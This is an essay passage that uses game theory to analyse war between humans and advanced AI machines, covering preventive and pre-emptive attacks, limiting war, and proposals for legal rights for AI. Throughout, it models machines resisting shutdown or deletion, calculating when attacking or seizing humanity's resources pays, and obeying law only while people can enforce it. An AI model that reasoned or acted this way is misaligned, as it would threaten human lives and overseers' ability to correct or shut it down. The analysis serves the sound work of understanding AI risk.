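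Suppose, in their model, that the winner of a war takes the whole resource and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of it by fighting. The machine's chance of winning is 50 percent, plus 4 points for every tenth of the resource it already holds. A machine that holds a tenth has a 54 percent chance. Humans can then expect 0.36 of the resource from war, so they would let the machine hold up to 0.64 to avoid one. But a machine that held 0.64 would have a 76 percent chance of winning and could expect about 0.66 from war, so it would attack. Humans who foresee this will fight at the start. Baliga and Sjöström note that a series of small concessions can sometimes prevent war, provided the stronger party can be trusted for at least a short time after each one.

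### Whether humans could act in time

A preventive attack requires people to notice that a machine is getting stronger, agree on a response and carry it out before the machine has finished. Israel's cabinet approved an attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in October 1980, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it the following June. Eight months was quick for a government, but a machine with a speed ratio of 10,000 would have had nearly 7,000 subjective years to prepare in that time.

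How long people would have to respond depends on what makes the machine stronger. If it needs new factories and power stations, its rise will take years, and people could attack the building sites. If better software is enough, its rise might take days, and a government could easily take longer to find out what had happened.

If people are too slow to use the opportunity, there is no preventive war. This gives some support to premise 4, but the outcome is still bad for humans. In the example, they would enter the later round against a machine with a 95 percent chance of winning and get at most 0.24.

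Their slowness also affects whether the machine attacks first. It might do so to forestall them, which would be a *pre-emptive* attack, one meant to get in ahead of an attack that seems imminent. This makes sense only if striking first is an advantage. Suppose it raises the machine's chance of winning now from 10 to 30 percent, so that the machine can expect 0.48. If it waits, it gets 0.76 if humans stay peaceful and 0.16 if they attack. With a probability *q* of a human attack, striking first is better when

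0.48 > 0.76 − 0.6*q*,

or when *q* is above about 47 percent. A machine that expects people to argue until it is too late will put *q* well below that and wait.

People who know they are slower than a machine can compensate in two ways, both risky. They can act earlier, when a machine is still weak, but then they might attack one that would never have threatened them. Or they can build systems that shut a machine down without human approval. Those systems could react in time, but a false alarm could start a war that no person had decided on.

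### Attacking out of fear

A pre-emptive war can start even if the machine isn't growing stronger. Suppose two evenly matched sides each hold half of a resource, war destroys a fifth of it, and the winner takes the rest. Suppose also that striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. A side that makes an unprovoked attack can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the resource, so each side would rather keep its half in peace. But a side that waits and gets attacked can expect only 0.32, while one that attacks at the same moment as its enemy can expect 0.4. With these numbers, each side should attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the other will.

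Fear can then escalate. The most nervous people attack even when the risk of being attacked is small. That raises the risk for people who are a little calmer, so they attack too, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström show that, under some assumptions, even a tiny chance that the other side is determined to go to war can lead everyone to attack, although nearly all of them would have preferred peace. They call this the Hobbesian trap.

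A side can sometimes avoid war by showing that it isn't preparing to attack, if parties bent on war are rare enough. Each side would have to give up some safety to reassure the other. A machine might keep all its copies in one data centre where people could reach them, and people might leave a long delay between deciding to switch a machine off and doing it.

The gap in speed gives people more reason than the machine to strike first out of fear. A fast machine would see most human attacks coming, but people might get no warning of an attack on their computers. A machine that wanted peace would therefore have to work harder to reassure people than they would to reassure it.

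Humans might also start a war for reasons that have little to do with machines. Goldstein points out that leaders sometimes use war to distract people from trouble at home, as some scholars think Argentina's rulers did when they invaded the Falklands in 1982. Machines that had taken many people's jobs would be a tempting target.

### Keeping a war limited

Wars differ greatly in how much they destroy, and enemies often hold back. Goldstein describes this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same.

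The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies keep a war limited with the help of *focal points*, lines so conspicuous that each side expects the other to notice them. A shoreline is one, and so is the difference between using no poison gas and using a little. Most of these lines hold because both sides would lose something if they were crossed. A country may spare enemy cities, for example, because its own could be bombed in return.

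Goldstein thinks a war with machines would lack many focal points. Machines may have no civilians, cities or territory, so they couldn't agree to spare ours in exchange for theirs. Many data centres are in or near cities, and bombing them could kill a lot of people. He suggests giving machines a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its border. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that enemies publish price lists for the damage they do. A list could match each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

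He may be too pessimistic about focal points. As long as machines and people use the same electricity grid, "nobody attacks power stations" is an obvious rule that protects both. A machine's last backup copy might also be as precious to it as a city is to us. But machines with their own power supply would no longer have this reason to spare the grid, and machines with copies everywhere would have less to fear from losing any one of them.

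### Legal rights as a way to peace

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and machines towards war. An AI system is its owner's property, so the owner can delete or retrain it at will, and the police and courts will back the owner. A machine with goals of its own has reason to resist shutdown, and it would have to worry about everyone who might help its owner. The table shows how they score the results.

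| | Machine attacks | Machine ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, machine 0 |
| **Humans ignore the machine** | Humans 0, machine 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack here means any attempt to permanently disable the other side, including shutting the machine down. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion depends on the scores, and Salib and Goldstein admit that other games might describe the situation better.

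Threatening a machine with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose people still made the machine work for them but treated it well enough for it to score 1,500, leaving 3,500 for themselves. The machine would rather obey than fight for 1,000. But this arrangement would fail if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because people couldn't then give the machine enough to keep it obedient without doing worse than if they had left it alone. People would also always gain by taking the right away again, and the machine would know that.

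Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting machines own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A court could enforce a machine's contract to trade a vaccine design for computing time, but not a contract not to start a war, since the winner could close the courts. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

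Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less violence between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from people who needed each other's goods and couldn't easily wipe each other out.

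The argument also needs more trust than it seems to. If trade is worth *R* in total, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above

1,000 / (*R* − 4,000).

When *R* is 5,001, that chance has to be 99.9 percent. The required chance falls to 50 percent when *R* reaches 6,000, after 2,000 trades, and to 10 percent at 14,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains a stable outcome. They suggest granting rights early, while machines are still weak enough for people to exploit, because giving up that advantage would show that people mean to cooperate.

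Impatience is a more serious problem. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their main example and suggest that it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is always better. Suppose a machine with a speed ratio of 10,000 makes one trade a day. If it discounts by 1 percent per calendar year, its future trades are worth about 110,000. If it discounts by 1 percent per subjective year, they are worth about 13. A fast machine that discounted this way would hardly care about next month's trade, or about winning a lawsuit that took a year.

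Patience doesn't guarantee peace either. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the usual argument for cooperation in repeated games assumes both players survive to punish each other, but the loser of a war may be gone for good. A patient winner then suffers the war's losses once and enjoys everything forever. Salib and Goldstein's example leaves this out, because winning is worth 5,000 in their table however long the future is.

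What matters is whether people add more to the machine's income than they take up. Measure everything as a share of what the machine would have if it owned the whole world undamaged. If humans hold a share *s* and trade with them adds *g*, the machine prefers peace when

1 − *s* + *g* > *p*(1 − *d*).

Suppose humans hold 30 percent of all resources and the machine holds the rest. If the machine has a 95 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of everything, trade with humans has to give the machine at least another 6 percent of the total for peace to be worth as much to it as war. If the machine is 99.9 percent sure of winning and war would destroy only a thousandth, trade has to add about 30 percent.

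Whether people could add that much depends on what machines are short of. Comparative advantage might leave people with useful work, but it doesn't guarantee them a living. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy is the scarce resource, a machine would rather use it itself than use it to keep workers alive. They are more hopeful if chips are scarce, since people don't need chips to survive. The current competition for electricity suggests that energy could well be a limit too.

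Rights could also help a machine get rich enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein answer that a machine strong enough to be dangerous would fight immediately without rights, so rights at least delay the war. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to self-improve without human oversight, and would give machines no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. They also suggest preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips if machines attack, which would hurt machines much more than people. This threat would keep *d* high, but it might frighten a machine that had no plans to attack.

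### Getting rich instead of fighting

Some people expect machines to prefer lawful wealth to conquest, even if nobody makes a special effort to make peace worthwhile for them. If machines are much better than people at nearly every job, they can earn far more than people do and soon own most of the economy. They could easily beat humans but would gain little by it, just as a billionaire would gain little by burgling a cleaner's flat.

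The last formula supports this up to a point. If machines already own 99.9 percent of everything, *s* is only 0.001. A war that they were 99.9 percent sure of winning and that destroyed only a thousandth of the world would still leave them slightly worse off on average. But greater wealth would also make victory more likely and the war less destructive. Whether peace lasts depends on which shrinks faster, the share that humans still hold or the expected loss from taking it. If the loss reaches zero first, only some concern for people or some respect for the law would stop the machines from taking the rest.

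No machine can follow this path today, because its earnings legally belong to its owner. Even a machine with property rights might not get rich easily, because if it charged a lot for its work, a company could train another machine to do the same job for less.

The machines would also have to be patient. If they began with 1 percent of the world's wealth and increased their share by 30 percent a year, they would need about 15 years to own half of it. At a speed ratio of 10,000, they would experience those years as 150,000 years, and they would have to obey human laws throughout.

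Defenders of this view reply that machines would want those laws for their own protection. Newer models will make today's models obsolete, so every machine has reason to fear a rule that lets the strong rob the weak. Similarly, we don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because we hope to be 80 ourselves. Machines also have different goals from one another, and might not see themselves as a single group with a common interest in robbing humans.

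This is a good reason to expect machines to have property law, but that law could exclude us. In 1832 the state of Georgia held a lottery to give Cherokee land to white settlers, while many Cherokee were still living on it. The settlers still trusted their own deeds. Machines might similarly deny property rights to humans without any machine expecting to lose its own. They could also obey the law only until people could no longer enforce it.

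If the law held, humans might do very well. If they kept only 0.01 percent of an economy that had grown a millionfold, they would own a hundred times as much as all humans together own today. But people who owned no land could still be priced out without anyone breaking a law, like the family that rents its farm.
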